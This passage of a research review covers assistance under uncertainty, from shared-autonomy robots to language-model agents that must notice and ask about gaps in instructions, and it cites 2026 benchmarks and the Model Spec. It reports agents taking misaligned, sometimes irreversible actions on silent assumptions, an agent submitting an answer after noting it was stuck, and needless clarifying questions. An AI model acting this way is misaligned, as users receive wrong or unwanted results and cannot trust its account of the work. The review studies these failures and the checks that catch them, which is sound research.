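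Liu and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation with 20 people, pausing each trial halfway. People thought the robot had understood them in 38 per cent of trials with ordinary assistance and 96 per cent with moderately legible movement. Fifteen people then steered a real arm towards one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible movement reduced their joystick effort by 27 per cent but lengthened the task by 12 per cent, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Liu and colleagues didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, and they warn that a clear, forceful movement could then be harder for the person to overrule.

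### How much to help, and from which list

Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, returned to blending but let the amount of help depend on the robot's whole belief about the person's goal. Suppose the best level of help, $\alpha$, is 0.2 if the person wants the cup and 0.8 if she wants the can, the two are equally likely, and the loss is the square of the error. If the robot picks one goal and uses its best level, it is right half the time and otherwise loses $0.6^2 = 0.36$, for an average loss of 0.18. If it uses 0.5, it loses 0.09 either way. They showed that the loss from not knowing the goal grows with the square of the differences between the goals' best levels of help, and is zero if the best level is the same for every goal. In their tests, the system had a 6.3 per cent higher success rate than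 earlier methods.

They also argue that a robot should help less when it is less sure of the goal. That can't always be true, because if every goal calls for the same level of help, that level is best whichever goal the person has. Turning the fork is such a case, so Javdani's robot was right to help with it while still unsure which of three bites the person wanted.

All these systems start with a list of goals. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, let the list change during the work. Their robot gives each goal a weight, which it updates from the person's joystick commands. At intervals, a language model proposes a new list based on a description of the scene and the goals already completed or rejected. After the person has opened the oven, for example, the list might include putting food in it. If the person's commands match nothing on the list, the robot hands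 back full control.

In a study with 12 people, this system reduced the time they spent steering. However, it helps with only the most likely goal at any moment, so it forgoes help that would serve several goals at once. A designer could combine the changing list of goals with Javdani's rule if the robot were fast enough at estimating the cost of reaching each new goal.

### Why simple assistants can do well

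The ideal policy that Javdani's rule approximates is hard to compute even in small, simple problems. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistant for a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete, even when the result of every action is certain. The problem is therefore as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and researchers don't expect to find a fast general method. Solving an ordinary partially observable MDP is only NP-complete under the same condition. Hidden-goal MDPs remain harder because the person's choices can still be random.

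The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The person and the assistant take turns setting variables to true or false. The person sets theirs at random and wants one particular clause of a formula to be true at the end. The assistant learns nothing about which clause it is until then, so it can be sure of success only if it has a strategy that makes every clause true, whatever the person does. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is PSPACE-complete. So it can be very hard to tell whether a whole plan suits every goal on a short list, even though it is easy to test a single step against that list.

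Fern and colleagues noted that a person's actions usually reveal much more than this. They therefore defined a narrower model, the *helper-action MDP*, in which the assistant offers to help with one possible action before each action the person takes. If the offered action suits the goal, the person accepts it and this earns 1 point. Otherwise the person ignores the offer without penalty. Opening a door fits this model, because the person can still open a different one. An assistant that knew the goal would never make a useless offer, so the regret is the number of offers the person turns down.

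The exact problem is still PSPACE-complete when actions have uncertain results, but a short-sighted rule comes close to the best. The assistant keeps the goals that fit everything the person has done so far, and offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by their initial probabilities. Suppose it offers action $i$ and the person does $j$ instead. The true goal must then be one that suits $j$ but not $i$. The assistant chose $i$ because the goals it suits had at least as much probability as those $j$ suits, so the goals that are left have at most half the previous total. After $n$ refusals, they have at most $2^{-n}$. The true goal $g$ is always among them, so

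$$n \le \log_2 \frac{1}{b_0(g)},$$

where $b_0(g)$ is its initial probability. The average of this bound over all goals is the entropy of the initial belief. With eight equally likely recipes, the person turns down at most three offers, however long the cooking takes. If the designer has no probabilities, the assistant can treat all goals as equally likely, and the bound is then $\log_2$ of the number of goals. In some problems, no assistant can get its average below half that figure.

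The guarantee assumes that wrong offers do no harm, so it covers fetching a bowl that Alice can ignore but not putting cherries in her pie. For more general problems, Fern and colleagues used the same belief-weighted sum of per-goal values as Javdani.

They tested such rules on 12 students who moved through a grid of rooms to fetch wood, food or gold while an assistant opened doors. The best version saved 55 per cent of the students' actions on average. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent. In simulations, looking several moves ahead raised the saving from 54 to 62 per cent but took 2.6 seconds per decision instead of 0.03. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) had already listed taking actions that help with many possible goals as one strategy for an assistant,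 alongside asking questions and serving the likeliest goals.

### Measuring help

Savings like these measure *helpfulness*, which *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration* (Freedman, Levine and colleagues) defines as the cost of the task when the person works alone minus its cost when the robot joins in. In the paper's example, a person needs nine steps to make a blueberry pie alone and six with a robot that preheats the oven and fetches things, so the helpfulness is 3 steps and the *relative* helpfulness is 3/9, or 33.3 per cent. *Normalised* helpfulness divides by the most that any robot could have saved. In the game with the doors, it was about 0.55/0.78, or 70 per cent.

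Helpfulness is negative if the robot keeps dropping the flour. It is minus infinity if the robot makes the pie impossible, for example by cutting the oven's power cord, and plus infinity if the person could never have made the pie alone. Helpfulness also depends on the goal. Preheating the oven helps with every pie, while boiling water is useless for a pie but very helpful for spaghetti.

The definition does not specify whose costs to count. If the robot's actions have zero cost, the most helpful robot does everything. In Javdani's feeding study, the fully autonomous robot was the fastest and needed no steering, but people on average ranked it below steering without help. The difference was not statistically significant. One person said that the autonomous robot "made me feel inadequate", and another had wanted the marshmallow instead of the food it chose.

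### Advising instead of acting

An assistant can leave the person in charge by only giving advice. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022), the person can't spell out the reward function, so the assistant suggests actions and the person makes the decisions.

A wrong suggestion does little harm if the person can spot it, but suggestions help only when the person accepts them. De Peuter and Kaski drop the helper-action model's assumption that people accept every suitable offer. Their assistant models the person's possible biases, so it can learn why someone rejects good advice and adapt. In their experiments, this assistant's advice earned the person more reward than automation did. Combining advice with automation earned more than advice alone but lost some of the safety guarantees. For Alice's pie, the robot might make the crust itself and only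 suggest a filling.

### Learning to work together over many rounds

So far, the assistant has adapted to a person whose behavior is fixed. If the two work together repeatedly, they can also develop a shared code. The learning algorithms by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues address this setting. Each round $t$ is a short assistance game in which the person acts, the assistant responds, and both earn a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The person's preference $\theta_t$ can change from round to round.

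They measure success by *assistance regret*:

$$R_T = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\right)\max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

The first term is about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of policies, $\pi_H$ for the person and $\pi_A$ for the assistant, would have earned, which is the most that an efficient algorithm can guarantee. Fern and colleagues compare the assistant with one that knows the goal, whereas this benchmark allows for the limits on what the person can signal. If Alice has only three gestures to show which of five fillings is her favourite, even the best pair can't always get the filling right.

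With ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are $10^{20}$ pairs of policies, too many to try them all. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that adding options to a plan brings diminishing returns, so an efficient method can get close enough to the best plan without trying every pair. Over $T$ rounds, the regret of their first pair of algorithms grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the two players agree beforehand on how sequences of the person's actions translate into assistant policies, the regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, and the same cut takes about 100 times as many rounds.

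The regret bound rises with the number of times the person changes the code and with how slowly the assistant catches up, which suggests that the person should rarely change it and the assistant should adapt quickly. Many standard learning algorithms would work for the assistant. The person must also follow a prescribed algorithm, which is a harder condition to meet, and the results don't show how well the assistant would do with someone who picks gestures out of habit.

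## Dividing an incomplete instruction given to a language-model agent

A person with a joystick corrects the robot's guess many times a minute. A *language-model agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a database or an email program, often gets a one-sentence instruction and then works alone. If the instruction is incomplete, the agent has to notice that itself.

### What makes an instruction underspecified

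*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) defines an instruction as *underspecified* when its wording and the available context together do not fix a single intended course of action. It distinguishes this from ambiguity, which is a property of the words. "Last quarter" has two meanings in any company whose fiscal year differs from the calendar year, but a note in the agent's files that all reports use fiscal quarters would show which one is meant. Conversely, "book a table for Friday evening" is clear English, but it is underspecified if the context doesn't give the number of guests.

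Each course of action that fits the instruction corresponds to a candidate reward. The agent only needs to settle the missing details that make a step reward-dependent. Other details make no difference to the person, such as which of two identical copies of a database the agent reads to write a report.

### Working through an example

Suppose that on 10 November a sales manager, Omar, tells an agent to "prepare last quarter's sales report and send it to the board". The company's fiscal year starts on 1 February, so the last fiscal quarter ran from August to October, while the last calendar quarter ran from July to September. The address book has two board lists, one with the seven directors and another that adds two observers from an outside investor. With two possible quarters and two possible lists, the instruction has four candidate interpretations.

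The agent can divide the job like this:

1. List the values that the tool calls will need, such as dates and recipients, and note which ones the instruction doesn't supply.
2. Look for the missing values where searching is quick, such as in earlier reports, and check that the necessary files and permissions exist.
3. Break the job into steps and mark each step with the missing values it depends on. If only part of a step depends on one, split the step.
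4. Ask one question that covers the values still missing.
5. Do the unmarked steps while waiting.
6. Hold back any irreversible step that depends on the answer.

Here the agent finds two earlier reports with the same layout, so it can reuse that layout. One report covers a fiscal quarter and the other a calendar quarter, so the agent still doesn't know which dates to use.

| Step | Missing value it depends on | When the agent does it |
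|---|---|---|
| Find the sales tables and check access | None | Before asking |
| Write the query with the dates left open | None | While waiting |
| Fetch the August and September figures | None | While waiting |
| Fetch the July and October figures | Quarter | While waiting, both months |
| Draft the layout with blank dates and totals | None | While waiting |
| Add up the quarter and write the commentary | Quarter | After the answer |
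| Address the email | Recipients | After the answer |
| Send it | Quarter and recipients | After the answer |

August and September belong to both quarters, so those figures are useful whatever Omar says. One of the other two months won't be needed, but fetching it takes seconds, so the step passes the test with a small tolerance. The agent runs the quick checks before asking its question because, if it lacks access, somebody may need a day to grant it. The tables may also reveal another gap, such as separate records of orders and payments, that the agent can ask about in the same message.

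The agent could ask, "Should the report cover August to October or July to September, and should it go to the seven directors only or also to the two investor observers?" Sending depends on both answers, so asking for them one at a time would delay the report twice. The agent could instead ask, "Shall I send the August to October report to the seven directors?" If it gives the fiscal quarter (August to October) a probability of 0.7 and the directors-only list 0.8, and the two are independent, it should expect Omar to say yes only 56 per cent of the time. Otherwise he has to explain which part is wrong.

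The agent can save the finished email as a draft but shouldn't send it, because it can't take confidential figures back from the observers. The sending step can be split too. The directors are on both lists, so if Omar says which quarter he means but forgets to say who should get the report, the agent can send it to the directors and ask again about the observers.

### Scoring the request separately from the action

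The procedure assumes that the agent notices the gaps. One way to make it check for them is to have it rate the instruction at every step. Many agents already report a single confidence score, but a low score can mean that the task is hard or that the request is incomplete, and only an incomplete request calls for a question. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore has the agent report two numbers. *Action confidence* is how likely the next action is to make progress. *Request uncertainty* runs from 0, when the goal has exactly one correct reading, to 1, when critical details are missing. The agent rates the request before choosing an action and must ask a question if the rating is 0.5 or higher. An agent working for Omar could be 95 per cent confident that its query will run and still rate the request at 0.5 or higher.

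Matsnev tested this with five language models on two sets of simulated tasks, online shopping and housework. Half of the tasks had a detail removed, so that "put a clean mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". Matsnev scored the agents by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of an agent's questions that were needed and the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked.

| Method | F1, housework | F1, shopping |
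|---|---|---|
| Two separate scores | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| One confidence score, which the agent can see at later steps | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| One confidence score, which the agent doesn't see again | 0.39 | 0.18 |

Using two scores clearly worked better than using one, by 36 and 73 per cent on the housework tasks. But an agent that asked about every task would have an F1 of 0.67, because half its questions would be needed and it would miss no task that needed one. The share of tasks on which the agent correctly decided whether to ask is more informative. With two scores, this share averaged 68 per cent on housework and 49 per cent on shopping, where the agent did no better than chance.

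The extra instructions also somewhat distracted the agent from the task. Over all the benchmarks, average task success was 28.6 per cent with the simplest method and 27.0 per cent with two scores. Matsnev read the failed attempts and found that the agent had often debated at length whether the goal was complete and then given little thought to the action. With all three methods, agents also succeeded less often than their scores implied. A high request score only triggers a general request for clarification, which in these tests revealed the complete goal. The score doesn't help an agent work out that it should ask Omar about the quarter.

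### Rewarding questions by what the answers reveal

Choosing a good question takes a measure of how much the answer helps. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model, the clarifier, to ask questions on behalf of a separate agent. In training they knew the user's true goal $G$, a text of $L$ tokens. They rewarded a question $Q$ with answer $A$ by how much the exchange raised the probability that the clarifier gave to that text, given the earlier history $x$:

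$$R = \frac{1}{L}\left[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\right].$$

If the four versions of Omar's goal are equally likely, an answer that settles the quarter raises the probability of the true version from 1/4 to 1/2, and an answer that settles both the quarter and the recipients raises it to 1. A question about the font leaves the probability unchanged and earns zero, the same as not asking. An irrelevant exchange can also lower the probability and earn a negative reward. In training, the simulated user revealed information only in response to specific questions, so that the clarifier couldn't earn rewards with vague ones.

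They then paired the clarifier with five agents on simulated retail and airline tasks. Average success rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, with about 1.2 questions per task. With a larger clarifier that lacked this training, the agents' success fell slightly to 23.0 per cent, with 2.6 questions per task. The trained clarifier's gain was 1.4 points on retail tasks and 5.4 on airline tasks, which it had never seen in training. But there were only 50 airline tasks, so 5.4 points is fewer than three extra successes per agent. One agent succeeded on 17.8 per cent of tasks with the clarifier and only 18 per cent with the complete instruction, so most of its failures had causes other than missing information.

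This clarifier decides after each tool call, once it has seen the result, whether to ask a question. This works when a search returns nothing. But if the agent's first mistake is sending an email to the wrong list, the question comes too late.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use a similar reward, which they call *counterfactual information gain*. They compare the real conversation with a copy in which the user's reply is blank:

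$$\log P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid \text{with the reply}) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid \text{reply blank}),$$

where $y$ is the correct final answer. The question stays in both versions, so it earns no credit for hints in its own wording. $P_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the model that doesn't change during training. When they let the changing model score its own questions instead, it asked on only 23 per cent of ambiguous requests, compared with 87 per cent with the frozen copy.

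This reward teaches the model how to ask, but it has no effect if the model never asks. They therefore added a second reward for deciding whether to ask.

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The test used 1,952 questions about financial tables. The score measured how closely the words of the model's answer matched the correct answer, with 1 as a perfect match. The fully trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.795. When trained without the information reward, it scored 0.744 and made less use of the replies it got. When trained without the reward for deciding when to ask, it scored 0.736 and asked on only 17 per cent of ambiguous requests.

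The fully trained model still asked clarifying questions on 26 per cent of clear requests. Only about 16 per cent of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so roughly six in ten of its questions were probably unnecessary. The users were simulated and always cooperative, and the model answered questions without using tools. The evidence that training improves the model's questions is therefore stronger than the evidence that an agent on a long task would know when to ask them.

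Both rewards can also favor questions whose answers don't change what the agent does, a weakness Cohn identified in choosing questions by how much uncertainty they remove. For example, learning why Omar wants the report might make his goal much clearer without changing any step. The agent can guard against this by asking only about values it has marked in its list of steps.

### Tracing each action back to the instruction

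She and colleagues approach the problem from the other end. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, looks at each tool call that an agent proposes and tries to trace it back to the user's words or to the results of earlier calls. It ignores tools that only read information and checks the ones that change something, such as sending an email or moving money. The check has three parts:

1. The tool must suit the current part of the task. If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends money to Daniel fails.
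2. Each value that should come from the context must be traceable to it. An amount of $300 fails if the user wrote $30, but $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850.
3. No other action may fit the context equally well. If the user says only "handle it" about some unpaid tickets, paying them fails, because refusing to pay would fit too.

In the second part, the system skips values the agent is supposed to write itself, such as the body of an email. In the third, it asks a language model which actions would fit without revealing the one the agent proposed, so that the model doesn't simply justify that choice. If any part fails, the system blocks the call, and the agent can ask the user.

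This approach was compared with the common practice of asking a language model directly whether an action is aligned with the user's request. The averages below are over 11 language models.

| Measure | Direct question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, mostly incomplete requests | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, office tasks | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Successful office runs interrupted | 31.2% | 13.0% |
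| Aligned runs interrupted, mostly incomplete requests | 10.9% | 14.5% |

The last difference is not statistically significant, but only 34 runs were aligned, so the test could easily have missed a real increase. On the office tasks, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed slightly more errors with ProvenanceGuard than with the direct question, so most of the benefit there went to weaker models. The check also took several seconds per case.

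This method suits Omar's example, because the agent can read tables and draft pages freely and the check applies when it sends the result. The check should catch a doubtful recipient list but might miss the wrong quarter, since the query only reads data and the agent writes the total into the text itself. She and colleagues also warn that the system judges each action against the agent's own plan, so it can approve a sensible step in a mistaken plan. A designer could make the check cover the quarter by making the reporting period a separate field that the agent has to fill in before sending.

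### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version included a guideline called "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, the assistant should consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and ask questions as appropriate. Identifying these actions is close to marking the reward-dependent steps.

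OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the aim as having models "exercise good judgment" where their instructions give no guidance, while still following what people intend and accepting their oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how past conversations and memories should affect a model's view of what someone wants.

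Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new Model Spec with the previous version and reports that the model should use such context without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. If Omar's last report used the fiscal quarter, that is evidence that this one should too, but an instruction that said "calendar quarter" would override it. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible readings if it can, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. An agent can cover both readings of "last quarter" by preparing both totals, but it can't cover both possible recipient lists, because the wider one includes people who perhaps shouldn't see the report.

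The new Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model may point out that a user could come to regret an angry email, but it must not treat that prediction as "a decision the user has already made". The passage is about second-guessing a clear request, but the same caution also makes sense for an incomplete one. The agent can tell Omar that it expects him to want the fiscal quarter, but he still makes the choice.

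OpenAI made two changes that affect irreversible steps. Models should now treat the side effects of their actions as real even if the task looks like a test, so an agent can't justify sending the email by assuming nobody will receive it. Users can also now override the principle "Control and communicate side effects", a change Mowshowitz regretted.

None of this specifies how sure a model has to be before it stops asking. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. The rules also describe OpenAI's aims, and the company acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes. By Mowshowitz's comparison, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI sets out rules of action.

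### How the division goes wrong

Silent assumptions are probably the most common failure. One study ran GPT-5 on 188 tasks that lacked necessary information and discarded six as unsuitable. The agent took a misaligned action in 148 of the other 182. In over 92 per cent of those runs, the first misaligned action came by the second step, which left little time for a person to step in. Signs of a silent assumption include a value in a tool call that nobody supplied, or a finished report that doesn't mention that there was a choice. Coding assistants trained for empowerment avoid some of these mistakes by stopping where the next step is hard to predict. An agent can also state its assumptions at the top of the report, but this only helps if the user reads them before sharing the report.

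Vague questions get no new information from the user. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. When the model asked "Could you provide more context?", the user only rephrased the request, and the model gave a wrong total of 131,028. After Li and colleagues trained it, the model asked "Which period are you asking about?", learned that it was 2019, and gave the correct figure of 73,260. A question is too vague if the reply rules out none of the possible interpretations. Sometimes the model only restates the request, or writes a question and then answers it itself.

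Some agents ask about everything. Li and colleagues tested a prompt that made an untrained model ask a question before every answer. It scored 0.177 on the financial tables, compared with 0.312 when it always answered at once. With another prompt that let it choose, the model asked on 41 per cent of clear requests and 33 per cent of ambiguous ones. A designer can compare these two rates to check whether an agent can tell clear requests from ambiguous ones, since an agent that can should ask much more often when a request is ambiguous. Deng and colleagues found that success rose with the number of questions allowed per task, up to a moderate number, and then levelled off or fell. They suggest that redundant exchanges distract the agent.

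A draft can also bias the user's answer. Suppose sales were 4.0 million in July, 3.1 million in August, 3.4 million in September and 4.6 million in October. The total is 11.1 million for the fiscal quarter (August to October) and 10.5 million for the calendar quarter (July to September). If the agent shows Omar a polished report with the fiscal-quarter figure and asks whether it looks right, he may well approve it because nothing in it looks wrong. His approval would then be weak evidence that he wanted the fiscal quarter.

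A designer can measure this bias by showing people different drafts at random. If 80 per cent approve the fiscal version and 60 per cent approve the calendar version, at least 40 per cent would have approved whichever version they saw, so their approval doesn't show which one they wanted. The agent can reduce the bias by leaving the dates blank until Omar has answered, or by showing both totals side by side. For the same reason, She and colleagues hid the proposed action from the model that checked it.

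## What tests of language-model agents show about when to ask

Omar's agent can ask him before it starts, do the steps that both quarters share while it waits for his answer, or pick a quarter and carry on. In 2026, several research groups tested how well such choices work. Most removed a detail from a complete instruction and counted how often agents still completed the task.

### Removing a detail from an instruction

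In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete instructions from three existing sets of tasks. MCP-Atlas tests how well agents use external tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software. They kept only tasks that agents could at least partly complete with the full instruction, so that later failures would mostly be due to the missing detail.

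A language model listed the details in each instruction. It scored each one for how badly the task would go without it and how easily an agent could guess it, and then rewrote the instruction without one or two of the most important. The details are of four kinds:

- The *goal* is what the agent has to produce, such as a spreadsheet of each employee's earnings.
- A *constraint* is a rule, threshold or period, such as what makes someone a "top" customer.
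- An *input* is a source the agent has to use, such as a particular dataset.
- *Context* is background knowledge, such as which people "the team" refers to.

On this scheme, Omar left out a constraint (the quarter) and some context (the recipients).

Agents then tried each of the 285 rewritten tasks several times. They always failed on 121, had mixed results on 94, and reliably succeeded on the other 70, where they had no need to ask about the gaps. Pu and colleagues chose this mix, so the proportions do not estimate how many gaps in ordinary instructions are harmless. They also discarded rewrites that had turned into a different but complete task, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users".

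To measure how much performance asking recovers, they gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing details. They counted a task as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded, which is generous. The table shows averages over the four or five models tested on each set.

| Tasks | Full instruction | Detail removed | Detail removed, agent can ask |
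|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Asking recovered over half of the loss on MCP-Atlas, a third on SWE-Bench Pro and a fifth on TheAgentCompany. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked in 97 per cent of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 73 per cent, but both gained 32 points. Sonnet asked 266 questions in 300 runs when the prompt described the user as a supervisor waiting to answer, and only 124 when it described a busy executive. Its gain in partial progress fell less sharply, from 25.6 to 16.7 points, so it had mostly dropped its less useful questions.

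Replacing a detail with a vague phrase can hurt an agent's performance more than deleting it. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 30 per cent of office tasks when Pu and colleagues deleted details, but on 19 per cent when they replaced them with vague phrases such as "the file". They suggest that a vague phrase leads agents to make a wrong assumption confidently, whereas an obvious gap may prompt them to ask.

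### Penalising needless and missed questions

An agent could do well on a test like this by asking about everything. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) discourages that strategy. Human annotators put 1,131 gaps into 300 database and software tasks, three to five in each. The gaps are missing values, ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. A simulated colleague gives the missing information if the agent asks about one of the gaps, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

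The score, Ask-F1, is a harmonic mean like Matsnev's F1, here of the share of questions that hit a gap (precision, $P$) and the share of gaps the agent resolved (recall, $R$):

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose a task has five gaps. An agent that asks fifty questions and resolves four of the gaps has a precision of 0.08 and a recall of 0.8, for a score of 0.145. An agent that asks only one question, which resolves a gap, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, for a score of 0.33. Both scores are poor, but the second agent asked its colleague 49 fewer questions.

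These are the results on the database tasks, again counting the best of three attempts.

| Model | Success with full information | Success when it has to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that hit a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On the software tasks, no model scored above 10 per cent when it had to ask. The drop is so large partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could hardly ever pass without the missing information. If Claude Opus 4.6 resolved each of four gaps independently with probability 0.61, it would resolve all four in 14 per cent of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts 36 per cent of the time. That is about what it scored, so an agent that notices most gaps can still fail most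 tasks.

In another experiment relevant to whether agents should ask before starting, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks and the question tool but no way to look at the database. It resolved 11 per cent of the gaps, down from 61 per cent with access. An agent may not notice that a "quick" pit stop is undefined until it sees that no column in the data defines one. Reading the tables is a reward-robust step because it is useful whichever definition the person has in mind and leaves the data unchanged. It also helps the agent work out what to ask. The effect was this large partly because the annotators chose gaps that would surface only during the work.

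Agents may also notice that information is missing and still not ask for it. In 45 per cent of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 had written in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for each question that addressed a gap, a smaller penalty for each that didn't, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. The model got better at both asking questions and finishing tasks. Training on database tasks also helped it with software tasks, and vice versa.

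### Supplying the answer partway through

In both tests, an agent that asks late may do badly because of its timing or because it asked badly. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, from May 2026, separates these causes by not letting the agent ask. It tested four models on 84 of Pu and colleagues' incomplete instructions, with one of the models tested on MCP-Atlas only, in over 6,000 runs. The missing detail arrived in a message from the user after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the actions that the same model needed with the full instruction. One such message was "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." For comparison, agents also did each task under two other conditions, one with the incomplete instruction and no message, and one with the full instruction from the start.

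The researchers expected the value of an answer to fall as the agent commits itself. Write $C_d(t)$ for the share of the agent's first $t$ actions that depend on the missing detail $d$, and $\text{VOI}_d(t)$ for the value of learning $d$ at that point. Their *commitment model* is

$$\text{VOI}_d(t) \le \text{VOI}_d(0)\,\bigl(1 - C_d(t)\bigr).$$

If Omar's agent begins with eight steps that suit either quarter, its commitment $C_d$ is zero, and his answer can be worth as much after step eight as at the start. If it instead takes six steps that assume the fiscal quarter and then two shared ones, $C_d$ is 6/8, and his answer can be worth at most 25% of its original value. In this model, the agent can keep $C_d$ at zero by taking shared steps first.

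If the definition is read literally, an agent's commitment can fall without the agent undoing anything. For example, if the second agent now does six more shared steps, its commitment falls to 6/14, about 0.43. Dividing by the planned length of the whole run would avoid this flaw. The model also treats every dependent step as permanent, though some are easy to redo.

A missing goal affects nearly every later action, so the researchers predicted that an answer about the goal would lose its value quickly. A missing input affects only the steps that use the data, and agents can often find the source by exploring, so they predicted a slower decline. They measured only success, not $C_d$.

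| Missing detail | No answer | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
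| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The first row matches the prediction. An agent that learned the goal 10 per cent of the way through the run did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. Learning the goal at 30 per cent gave only a quarter of the benefit of knowing it from the start, and learning it at 70 per cent gave none. The sample is only 18 pairs of task and model, so the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 is a fall from 14 successes to 9.

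Success fell more slowly with delay when the missing detail was an input, but answers about inputs helped less to begin with. On MCP-Atlas, an answer about an input raised the success rate by 0.13 when it came 10 per cent of the way through the run and by 0.03 at 30 and 50 per cent. An answer about the goal raised it by 0.38, 0.10 and 0.04 at the same points, so it still helped slightly more at the midpoint. The researchers advise agents to settle the goal within the first few actions and say that questions about inputs can wait a little longer, up to halfway. The advice about goals has much better support than the advice about inputs.

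### Whether a late answer does harm

The detailed results don't support the abstract's claim that any kind of answer arriving after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Across all three sets of tasks, there are 22 results for answers that arrived at 70 or 90 per cent. Success was lower than with no answer in 6 of them, the same in 4 and higher in 12. On SWE-Bench Pro it was higher in all 8. For example, success was 0.68 when constraints arrived at 90 per cent, against 0.56 with no answer. The body of the paper notes that constraint answers stayed above the no-answer baseline on SWE-Bench Pro.

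A late answer can leave an agent worse off than no answer. In one office task, agents learned halfway through that all figures should be in thousands. Some made rounding or formatting errors while rescaling reports they had already written, and scored lower than agents that were never told the rule. On MCP-Atlas, input answers at 90 per cent lowered success from 0.33 to 0.25. But three of the six shortfalls are only 0.01, and the largest, from 0.60 to 0.40 for context answers on MCP-Atlas at 70 per cent, comes from only five task-model pairs.

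The software results probably held up because an agent can rewrite code it has already written. It may also have helped that some repairs took a single action, so for those all five messages arrived at the same moment. And a separate message may stand out more than a phrase in a long instruction. Agents that received the missing input at 10 per cent succeeded on every SWE-Bench Pro task, whereas agents with the full instruction scored 0.83.

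### A measure of guessing

The agents in this experiment did not know that an answer was coming. They guessed the answer and built on their guess, without trying to keep to steps that would suit any answer. The falling success rates therefore measure the harm from guessing and learning the true answer later, but not the effect of doing work that every possible answer requires while the question is open.

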